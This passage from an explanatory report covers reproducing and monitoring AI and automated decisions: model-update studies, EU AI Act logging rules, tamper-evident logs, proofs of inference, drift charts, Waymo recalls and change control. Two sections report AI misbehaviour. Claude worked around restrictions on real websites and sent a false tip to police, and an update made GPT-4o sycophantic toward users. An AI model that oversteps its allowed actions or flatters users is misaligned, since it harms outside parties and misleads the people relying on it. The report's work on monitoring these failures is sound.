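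| Historical outcome | Does a rerun reach the verdict that was reached then? |
| Process | Do the facts and intermediate steps that matter also match? |
| Exact trace | Is every word of the record the same? |

### Han's four studies

To see how a supplier's updates affect old decisions, Han wrote 32 cases, eight each on credit, trading, suspected money laundering and rebalancing investments. Four releases of Claude Opus, spanning 185 days, judged every case three times each. Han treated the first release's most frequent verdict on each case as the original decision. The second release reproduced all 32 original decisions, but the number reproduced then fell to 29 (a share of 0.906). Every changed verdict was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy", and some may have been better. The third and fourth releases differed in which verdicts they changed, so a bank could not tell from the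 overall rate which past decisions it could no longer reproduce.

The supplier also controls the settings used to repeat a decision. Han could not set the temperature to zero on Claude Opus 5. This was possible on Claude Haiku 4.5, but one of its 320 runs still differed from the usual verdict for that case.

In a second experiment, Han kept the model the same and changed only how the agents were organised. He ran a small Llama model locally at temperature zero, first as one agent and then as ten agents passing reports to a final decider. Each arrangement gave the same verdict every time it was run on a given case, but the two arrangements agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Each case allowed two or three actions, so random choices would have agreed on a third to a half of them. A bank that reorganises its agents could therefore change its lending policy unintentionally.

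Getting the same verdict again is also weak evidence that the system reached it the same way. When Han left the temperature unset, the agents' written reports differed between runs in all 32 cases, but the verdict differed in only 25. Someone checking only verdicts would have missed the differences in the other seven.

The problem can arise even in a simple model that involves no randomness or agents. Han fitted a statistical model of credit risk to 5,808 real applications for home equity loans, then refitted it to 7,745 using the same method and thresholds. On 1,937 other applications, the two versions were almost equally good, with AUCs of 79.01% and 78.99%, but they reached different decisions on 23. In one case, the old version put the risk at 0.5580 and refused the loan because its limit was 0.55. The new version put the risk at 0.5488 and referred the application to a person. Each version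 gave the same answer whenever Han ran it, but a bank that had kept only the new version could not reproduce the refusal or use that version to explain it.

Keeping the old version takes almost no storage, because the model has only five inputs. Han reran that version and got the same refusal. Han then changed three inputs separately, and each change lowered the risk below 0.55, as the stated reasons for the refusal implied. The bank could therefore check its explanation as well as reproduce its decision.

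Finally, Han took 32 of the real applications, of which the old credit model had refused 12, referred 10 and approved 10. A small Llama model, working alone at temperature zero, produced an identical record on every run, so a bank that monitored only reproducibility would have given it a perfect score. But it approved all 32 applications, including the 12 that the old model had refused.

To detect this, Han measures how widely the verdicts spread over the permitted actions:

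differentiation = −Σ q log q / log L

Here q is the share of cases that receive each action, and L is the number of actions. The value is 0 if every case receives the same action and 1 if the cases divide evenly among the actions. The old model's decisions would score 0.997. When Han left the temperature unset and used fifty agents, the small model refused 30 of 32 applications and a larger Llama model referred 30 of 32, so both scored 0.213. A system that chose at random would also score high, so a high score does not mean the decisions are right.

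Han warns against reading the results as estimates of how often such failures happen. Three of the studies had only 32 cases, and Han invented the cases in two of them. Even if the cases were a random sample, recovering 29 of 32 verdicts would give a 95% confidence interval from 76% to 97%. The differentiation score is also unstable. For one arrangement of forty agents, it rose from 0.214 to 0.414 when Han used three repetitions instead of five.

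The comparison of processes uses a rough proxy, which is whether two reports contain the same numbers and mention the same actions. It ignores units, negation and what each number refers to, so "Income is 50,000" and "debt is 50,000" could count as a match. Adding agents also means more reports have to match and each agent has more text to read, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of a longer chain. Han did not measure the quality of explanations.

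Han also did not test the theory's predictions about whole industries, such as the prediction that one supplier's update could make many firms lose their evidence at once. Two systems assessed between 78% and 90% of automated mortgage decisions each year from 2019 to 2023 in six large US states. This shows how heavily lenders rely on the same systems, but not that any of them lost the ability to check a past decision.

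### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial changes, and to monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the article lists minimum contents: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. It has no such list for other systems, so the provider of a sepsis tool might comply without recording everything needed to reconstruct a particular score.

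Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs that the organisation controls, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Banks keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* adds that providers must explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give authorities access to them.

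Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. A hospital that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted July's logs before a patient's family complained in February. A better period would be based on how long patients have to make a complaint or a legal claim.

These duties take effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028, but they may become lighter for some products. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the European Commission can limit certain requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, for AI safety components where the rules for the product itself protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide where this applies.

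In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the supervisors, states that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope" of the new version. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that other AI models are still covered, so the guidance would apply to Han's simple credit model but not to the agents. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

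Banks still have responsibilities for their AI agents. Under a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, their own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Lenders must still be able to give applicants the reasons for a refusal, which is difficult without records. The supervisors promised to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but in July that request was still at the planning stage, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

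### Logs that reveal tampering

The family may reasonably ask how they can know that nobody edited the log after the complaint. The hospital can answer with a hash function, which turns any record into a short fingerprint. Changing even one digit of the record produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another record with the same one. The hospital can link its records in a chain:

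fingerprint of record n = hash(record n, fingerprint of record n − 1)

A change to one record then changes every later fingerprint. If the hospital sends its latest fingerprint to an outsider every night, it cannot secretly change any record made before the last one was sent. Without the outsider, it could alter a record and recalculate the later fingerprints.

Checking one entry in a chain may mean reading many others. A hash tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs, then pairing the results, until one is left. For a month's 960,000 records, the family would need only their own record and 20 other fingerprints to confirm that the record is in the log, and they would not see any other patient's data. The hospital should add a secret random number to each record before computing its fingerprint, since someone could otherwise guess a patient's readings and test whether the fingerprint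 matched. When the retention period ends, the hospital can delete the records and keep the fingerprints.

Such a log proves only that an entry has not changed since the outsider received the fingerprint. It cannot show that the entry was true when it was written or that every event was recorded. The hospital can look for missing entries by comparing the log with its admission records. A patient who stayed for five days should have about 480 scores, so a missing hour would stand out.

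### Proving that a stated model produced an output

A provider could run a cheaper model than the one it records in the log. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed models cannot verify which model the provider ran, what numerical precision and hidden instructions it used, or how much reasoning it did.

A provider can use a cryptographic proof to show that a particular model produced an output from a particular input. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights (its learned parameters), and each proof is checked against that fingerprint. The proof system turns the steps of the calculation into equations and tests random combinations of them. If any step is wrong, the test will almost certainly fail, so the checker doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation or have the weights.

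*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of a reply, including any random choices, which must follow from a seed that the provider did not choose. It uses only whole numbers, so the same input and seed always give the same text. Anthropic's FlashProve proves outputs of a much larger model, Llama 4, and hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token per proof. The figures for FlashProve below come from *Maverick* (2026), and those for zkLLM, an older system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

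| System | What it proves | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One run of Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | One token from Llama 4 after a prompt of 1,024 tokens | 59 seconds | About 21 seconds |
| Sable | A sequence of 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B | 93 seconds | 19 seconds |

Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens on a rented chip. If the sepsis tool processed that many tokens for each of its 960,000 monthly scores, proving all of them would cost about $61,000 a month and require 34 chips running continuously. The hospital could instead keep the inputs and seeds and request a proof only when someone disputes a score. This should work with Sable because the provider can repeat the calculation exactly if it has kept the old weights.

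Exactness also reduces accuracy somewhat. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, compared with 83.2% for the original. The provider has to serve customers this version, since a proof about it would not apply to answers from the original. The hospital would also need to test it separately, because the two versions differ.

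Sable has other limits. A proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes, and roughly 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct a secret model. Solberg therefore recommends the system for auditors and for models whose weights are already public. Song aims to prove responses from closed models without changing how providers normally run them, but this work is at an early stage, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

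Checking can take less computation if the customer accepts that some errors may be missed, or does the checking as the model runs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the provider commit to all the intermediate values with a hash tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveal only those along chosen paths through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds, but errors outside those paths may go unnoticed. In *Maverick*, the customer's own computer checks the calculations during the run, and the provider does no extra work. The customer needs 3.3 gigabytes of stored data to check Llama 4.

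None of these proofs shows that an output is right. If a nurse entered a temperature of 37 °C instead of 39 °C, a proof would confirm that the tool correctly calculated a low score from the wrong reading. Even if all the readings were correct, the patient might still be one of the 20 in 100 whom the tool is allowed to miss. A proof can, however, show whether July's decision came from the model the hospital tested, provided the hospital stored the fingerprint of version 3.2 when that version passed its test on 400 cases. If the fingerprint in July's proof is different, the provider was running a model that the hospital had never tested.

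## Monitoring a running system and re-checking it after changes

Good records let the hospital reconstruct what happened to a patient overnight after a complaint. To notice that the tool is getting worse before anyone complains, the hospital has to review those records routinely. Suppose version 3.2 caught 340 of the 400 sepsis cases (85%) in its silent test, and every general ward has used it since June 2027.

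### What to watch and when it arrives

| Signal | In the sepsis example | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Average temperature, share of blood tests missing | Within minutes | Whether the alerts are right |
| Outputs | Share of admissions with an alert, usually about 14% | Within a day | Alerts on the wrong patients at the usual rate |
| User overrides | Share of alerts that nurses dismiss | Within a shift | Patients who had no alert to dismiss |
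| Incidents | A patient collapses with untreated sepsis | Hours to weeks | Failures that an attentive nurse made harmless |
| Complaints | Reports from staff, patients and families | Days to months | Harm that nobody connects with the tool |
| Confirmed outcomes | Doctors' reading of the month's charts | About two weeks after the month ends | Anything that has gone wrong since |

The fast signals take little effort to collect, and they are best at catching mundane failures. If the laboratory's connection breaks on a Saturday, the share of missing blood tests rises to 100% within the hour, which is obvious without statistical analysis.

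Overrides are harder to interpret. Most alerts are false even when the tool performs as claimed, so nurses should dismiss most of them. If the share they dismiss rises from 70% to 85%, the tool may have got worse, or the nurses may have lost patience with it. A doctor could find out which by examining a random sample of the patients whose alerts the nurses dismissed.

### Changes in inputs and changes in what is correct

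Drift is a change over time that can make earlier test results out of date. In a sepsis example, x stands for a patient's readings and y for whether the patient has sepsis. One kind of drift changes how often each set of readings occurs, P(x), for example because a hot summer brings in more elderly patients. Another changes the chance that a patient with given readings has sepsis, P(y | x).

The hospital can see the first kind without knowing who had sepsis. A common measure, which banks use for credit models, is the population stability index. It divides patients into groups and adds up, over all groups,

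(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 20% of patients admitted during the test were under 40, 50% were from 40 to 69, and 30% were 70 or over, and these shares are now 15%, 45% and 40%. The index is 0.014 + 0.005 + 0.029 = 0.048. By a rule of thumb with little theory behind it, values below 0.1 are small and values above 0.25 are large.

The index measures how much the patients have changed, which is a poor guide to how much the tool's results have changed. Tuttle and colleagues found that Epic's sepsis model caught a much smaller share of cases in young patients than in old ones. Even a modest change in patients' ages could therefore change the overall share of cases it catches. A large index may be harmless if the tool works equally well for the new patients.

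The correct answers can change even when a system's inputs and outputs stay the same. Suppose the hospital adopts a broader definition of sepsis, so that the same patients include 120 cases a month instead of 100. The tool gives the same alerts as before, but it now catches 90 of 120 cases (75%) instead of 85 of 100 (85%). Only doctors reviewing charts under the new definition would detect this drop.

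Some monitoring methods estimate accuracy from the model's own scores. If the tool gives 100 patients a 30% risk each, the method estimates that about 30 of them have sepsis. This can work when only the mix of patients has changed. It fails when P(y | x) changes, because patients with a score of 30% may no longer have a 30% risk.

### How long a fall can stay hidden

With 100 sepsis cases a month and a true sensitivity of 85%, the standard error of the monthly figure is

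√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points

A fall to 75% is nearly three standard errors, so it usually shows within a month or two. How soon depends on where the hospital sets its alarm:

| The alarm sounds if the tool catches | False alarms while the true rate is 85% | Chance of an alarm each month at 75% | Average wait at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 or fewer (about two standard errors below 85) | One in 45 months | 71% | 1.4 months |
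| 74 or fewer (about three) | One in 28 years | 45% | 2.2 months |
| 69 or fewer | Almost never | 10% | 10 months |

The last row is the hospital's own rule for stopping full use. That rule would detect a collapse quickly, but the tool could run below its promised 80% for most of a year without triggering it. The hospital therefore needs a second, more sensitive alarm that prompts an investigation while the tool stays on.

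These figures assume that doctors read every chart. If they read only one in five of the charts without an alert, the uncertainty about missed cases raises the standard error to about 7.5 points. Reading fewer charts saves doctors' time but delays noticing a fall in performance.

Small groups are much harder to protect. Patients with no earlier records at the hospital account for about 10 sepsis cases a month, which gives a standard error of 11 points, larger than the fall itself. The hospital has to pool several months. The number of cases it needs for an 80% chance of detecting the fall is roughly

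((1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.10)² ≈ 113

At 10 cases a month, that takes 11 months, so the fall can go undetected for most of a year. It takes longer if the pooled months include some from before the fall.

### Control charts and the price of false alarms

Factories have dealt with this problem since the 1920s, when the American engineer Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart. The hospital would plot each month's figure around a centre line at 85, with limits three standard errors away, at about 74 and 96. Staff would look for a cause only when a point fell outside the limits, because reacting to ordinary variation wastes effort and can make things worse. The upper limit is useful too, because a month with 98 of 100 cases caught might mean that the doctors reading the patients' charts had started to look at the alerts first.

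A Shewhart chart judges each month separately, so it is slow to detect a small lasting fall. A cumulative sum chart carries the evidence forward:

new total = old total + 80 − cases caught, or zero if that is negative

Here 80 is halfway between the rate the hospital expects and the rate it wants to detect. If the tool catches 77, 78 and 76 cases in successive months, no month crosses the limit at 74. But the total rises from 3 to 5 to 9, so an alarm set at 8 would sound in the third month.

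Each added chart increases the chance of a false alarm. If the hospital watches 20 independent measures with the two-standard-error limit, it has a 36% chance of at least one false alarm each month, compared with 6% for the wider limit. A fall in performance is also harder to detect in small groups. For a group with 10 cases, an alarm set at 6 or fewer catches would sound in 5% of ordinary months, and in only 22% of months after the catch rate fell to 75%.

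False alarms use up doctors' time, and staff who have investigated several may be slower to investigate the next. But if the rate falls from 85% to 75% for a month, about ten more patients get no warning. For the main measure, a hospital could reasonably accept one needless investigation every four years to find such a fall sooner. For dozens of minor measures, it would do better to use wider limits or to investigate only after two bad months in a row.

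### Rare harms on the road

Some harms are too rare to track with a monthly chart. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as American drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in the United States.

| What the miles would show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
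|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get about 275 million miles. The second row requires enough driving to observe about 96 deaths, because (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

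Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has since driven a comparable distance. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 182 crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had.

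This is strong evidence about injuries but still weak evidence about deaths. The distance is almost exactly RAND's lowest figure, but that figure applies only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to assess fatal crashes separately.

Many people do not report minor injury crashes to the police, so the company raised the human crash rate in its comparison to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be large, at about 74%. The figures combine every software release, so they describe the service's history better than the version now on the road. They also leave out freeways, where the cars had driven too little for a comparison.

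An independent study reached a similar result with older data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The researchers could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. The institute's president considered the current system inadequate for continuous monitoring as fleets grow.

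### Faults that an injury rate does not reveal

A system with a low injury rate can still have a specific, repeated fault. In September 2025 Waymo deployed software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way before the update, but it caused this behaviour only afterwards.

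The company's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found the cause, and a corrected version went out between 5 and 17 November. No collision occurred, so tracking injuries would not have revealed the fault, whereas counting traffic violations could reveal it within weeks.

Finding a fault quickly is little use if the repair doesn't fix it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the update had been adequate, and said that most of the known incidents came after Waymo had reported it complete. That count alone doesn't show whether the update was adequate, because the period after it lasted a year and the period before it about two months, so the rate might have fallen even though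 more incidents came after it. To compare the rates, the regulator would need to know how often the cars met stopped school buses in each period.

The freeway faults followed a similar course. In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past signs into closed construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's motor vehicle department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling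 the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already completed the software update for it. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and had no remedy yet. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

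The recalls show that Waymo's tests before the June return to freeways had not covered enough of the ways a lane can be closed. They don't contradict the 82% figure, which covers city streets, because Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the closed lanes. Potter writes that the department now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, though it has set no date for deciding. A useful proof would include how many closures of each kind the cars had encountered and how many they had entered.

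### Actions that nobody was watching for

Monitoring also fails when people look in the wrong place. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and while staff were using it inside the company. Some of the websites were run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

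In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

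Mistakes made during a test are harmless only if the test is cut off from the outside world. Because they normally are harmless, people may watch a test less closely than a released product. For an agent with internet access, the most useful thing to monitor is the list of outside systems it has contacted, since a message to a police website, for example, would be out of place in almost any test. A program could compare each day's list with the sites the test requires, and someone would know of an unexpected contact the next morning.

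### Which changes call for a new check

A monitored system still needs a fresh check when someone changes it, since waiting for the charts means letting patients discover the fault. Repeating the full test after every change would be slow, though, and might discourage useful repairs. The hospital can match the check to the change:

| Change | Smallest reasonable check |
|---|---|
| A new alert threshold | Recount catches and alerts from the stored scores |
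| A retrained scoring model | Run both versions on the same recent cases, then run the new one silently |
| A new release of the language model that reads notes, or new instructions for it | Rerun a fixed set of notes, then compare the whole tool's alerts |
| A new laboratory machine | Measure the same blood samples on both machines and compare the scores |
| Use on children | A full new test, because the results for adults may not carry over |
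| A different colour for alerts on the screen | Observe whether nurses respond as before |

The check has to include behaviour the developers did not mean to change. When Waymo's engineers changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, they broke the way the cars waited for school buses. Software engineers call a test that looks for such damage a regression test. The hospital should keep a collection of cases the tool once got wrong and now gets right, and run every new version on it.

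The hospital also needs to know when the tool has changed. Its contract can require the provider to give notice, but the provider may not know that a supplier has replaced a model, so the hospital could also run the same 50 notes through the tool every night. If several answers change on the same night, someone should find out why before patients arrive in the morning.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

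Suppose the provider offers version 3.3, and the hospital runs both versions on the same 1,000 admissions:

| | 3.3 right | 3.3 wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 right | 860 | 30 | 890 |
| 3.2 wrong | 45 | 65 | 110 |
| All | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

The new version fixes 45 errors and makes 30 new ones, a net gain of 15 cases, or 1.5 percentage points. The 925 cases on which the versions are both right or both wrong say nothing about which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 75 cases would be as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

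(45 − 30)² / (45 + 30) = 225 / 75 = 3.0

The usual threshold is 3.84, which chance alone would exceed 5% of the time. The result is below that, so the hospital cannot yet say that version 3.3 is more accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.2 to +3.2 points. If the proportions stayed the same, about 1,280 cases would reach the threshold.

Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison much more sensitive. If the hospital had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 admissions and got the same two accuracy figures, the statistic would have been only about 1.2, because differences between the patients would have added noise.

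The hospital should also read the 30 new errors, whatever the value of the statistic. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis and version 3.2 missed 8 of them. Suppose also that the 45 errors version 3.3 fixes are 43 false alerts and 2 missed cases, while its 30 new errors are 22 false alerts and 8 missed cases. The new version is then right more often overall, but it misses 14 sepsis patients instead of 8, and its sensitivity drops from 84% to 72%. A provider that reported only the gain in accuracy would leave out this drop.

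### An update that passed its checks

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had generally scored well on the company's automated evaluations. A small share of users had also tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on similar groups of people, and seemed to like it.

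Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that measured sycophancy, so these impressions were its only evidence against good quantitative results, and it went ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. A check works best when it measures something the developers did not train the model to increase.

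OpenAI said afterwards that it would block a release over behavioural problems even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. That seems right, though decisions based on testers' impressions are hard to audit. The hospital could make a similar rule more precise by requiring a written answer to any objection from an experienced nurse before a new version goes live.

### Changes agreed in advance

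If regulators must approve every update to a system that changes often, makers may leave known faults in place for months, but without any approval the version in use may soon have little in common with the one the regulator examined. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the plan three parts: a description of the changes the maker intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and release them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

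The sepsis tool's provider might plan to retrain the model once a year on newer records. It could commit to testing each version on at least 620 new sepsis cases, and to releasing it only if the whole confidence interval for sensitivity lies above 80%. The provider would then have set its pass mark before seeing any results, and the FDA would have had a chance to object to it.

A weak plan could let quality slip gradually. If it allows each version to be up to two points worse than the one before, three updates could take the tool from 85% to 79%, below the level claimed for it, even though each update passed. Each new version should therefore also meet a fixed minimum. The arrangement is also weak because the FDA approves the test beforehand, but the maker runs it and decides whether the device has passed.

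The EU AI Act uses a similar idea to define a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee in its original conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect whether the system complies or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. A high-risk system changed in this way needs a new conformity assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

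Whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system legally becomes its provider. If the hospital moved the alert threshold within a range given in the instructions, it would probably remain a deployer. If it retrained the model on its own patients without the original provider's involvement, it might become responsible for the technical documentation, the conformity assessment and everything else the Act requires of a provider. Few hospitals could manage that, so they have a strong reason to ask the original provider first.

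### European duties once a system is in use

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The data may come from deployers, whom Article 26 requires to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

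None of these articles sets a sample size or a limit for acceptable decline, so a provider could comply with a plan that would take a year to reveal a fall from 85% to 75%. A hospital buying the tool should ask to see the plan and work out how soon it would reveal a fall large enough to matter.

Article 73 deals with serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident once it has established that the system caused it or probably did, and no later than a deadline that runs from when it learned of the incident:

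| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider must then investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause without first telling the authorities. For medical devices, the Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's medical device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries. The sepsis tool's provider would mostly follow that law.

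Proving that a tool caused harm is hard when the tool is allowed to miss some cases. If a patient dies after getting no alert, the provider may argue that the illness caused the death and that the miss was among the 20 in 100 it said to expect. The hospital may answer that nurses had stopped checking because they relied on the tool. No one can tell from a single death which side is right, but a cluster of deaths might make it clear, so the hospital should record every suspicious miss, including those it doesn't have to report.

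### Switching a system off

Retiring the tool is also a change, so the hospital should check its effects. The nurses may have come to depend on the alerts, so the hospital could withdraw them from two wards first and compare how soon patients with sepsis get treatment before and after. It should find out which other programs use the tool's scores, because a bed-planning system that stops receiving them might treat every patient as low-risk. Staff also need clear notice of the shutdown date, since a nurse who doesn't know that the tool is off could assume that a patient without an alert doesn't have sepsis.

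Complaints can arrive after the tool is retired, so someone must still be able to examine its decisions. The EU AI Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market. For a tool sold in 2028 and retired in 2037, that requirement would end only a year after retirement, though other laws may require longer. The provider may also delete the old model or go out of business, leaving the hospital with records of the scores but no way to reproduce them. Before the tool is installed, the hospital's contract should state who will keep a working copy of each version and for how long. When that period ends, the hospital should delete the patient data it no longer has a legal reason to hold.

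## Finding out what a system does to people over years

Monthly charts can tell the hospital how many sepsis cases the tool catches, but not what the tool does to nurses' skills. Suppose that nurses recognised 78% of simulated sepsis cases without the tool's help in February 2027, just before the hospital introduced it, and 70% in March 2029. Staff turnover could also explain the fall, so the hospital would need to know how its nurses would have done in 2029 without the tool, which nobody can observe. A similar group that never had the tool is the best substitute. If nurses at a neighbouring hospital without one went from 77% to 73% over the same period, a reasonable estimate of the tool's effect is

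(70 − 78) − (73 − 77) = −4 percentage points

On this estimate, half of the decline would have happened anyway. The calculation assumes that, without the system, skills at the two hospitals would have changed by the same amount. That would be wrong if, for example, only the neighbour had lost its best teacher.

### Four designs, from strongest to weakest

| Design | What researchers compare | Cost | Usual flaw |
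|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People or wards that get the system by chance with those that don't | High, often thousands of people and years of follow-up | The system may be out of date when the results arrive |
| Staggered introduction | Sites that have the system with sites still waiting for it | Moderate, since some sites must wait and all must measure the same things | The comparison ends when the last site starts |
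| Before-and-after comparison | The same place at two times | Low, because existing records are often enough | Anything else that changed in the meantime |
| Follow-up of users | People who use the system a lot with people who use it less | Low to moderate, mostly for repeated surveys | Heavy users differ from light users to begin with, and many people drop out |

Random assignment is the strongest design because it makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Introducing the system in stages is nearly as strong if the order is random. The hospital already plans to start on two wards in March 2027 and on the others in June, so it can compare the two groups of wards for three months. That may be long enough to see whether patients get treatment sooner, but far too short to detect a loss of skill. Ten hospitals that introduced the tool in random order over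 three years could learn much more.

The ranking assumes that each study is done well. A randomised trial that loses half its participants may be less reliable than a careful study of a staggered introduction.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial shows what a strong design can achieve and how long it takes. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray), but radiologists are in short supply. From April 2021 to December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas in the images. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

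The results came out in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the interim analysis, and the expert panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later detection figures. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

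| Measure, per 1,000 women | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found at screening, full trial | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 | 1.76 |

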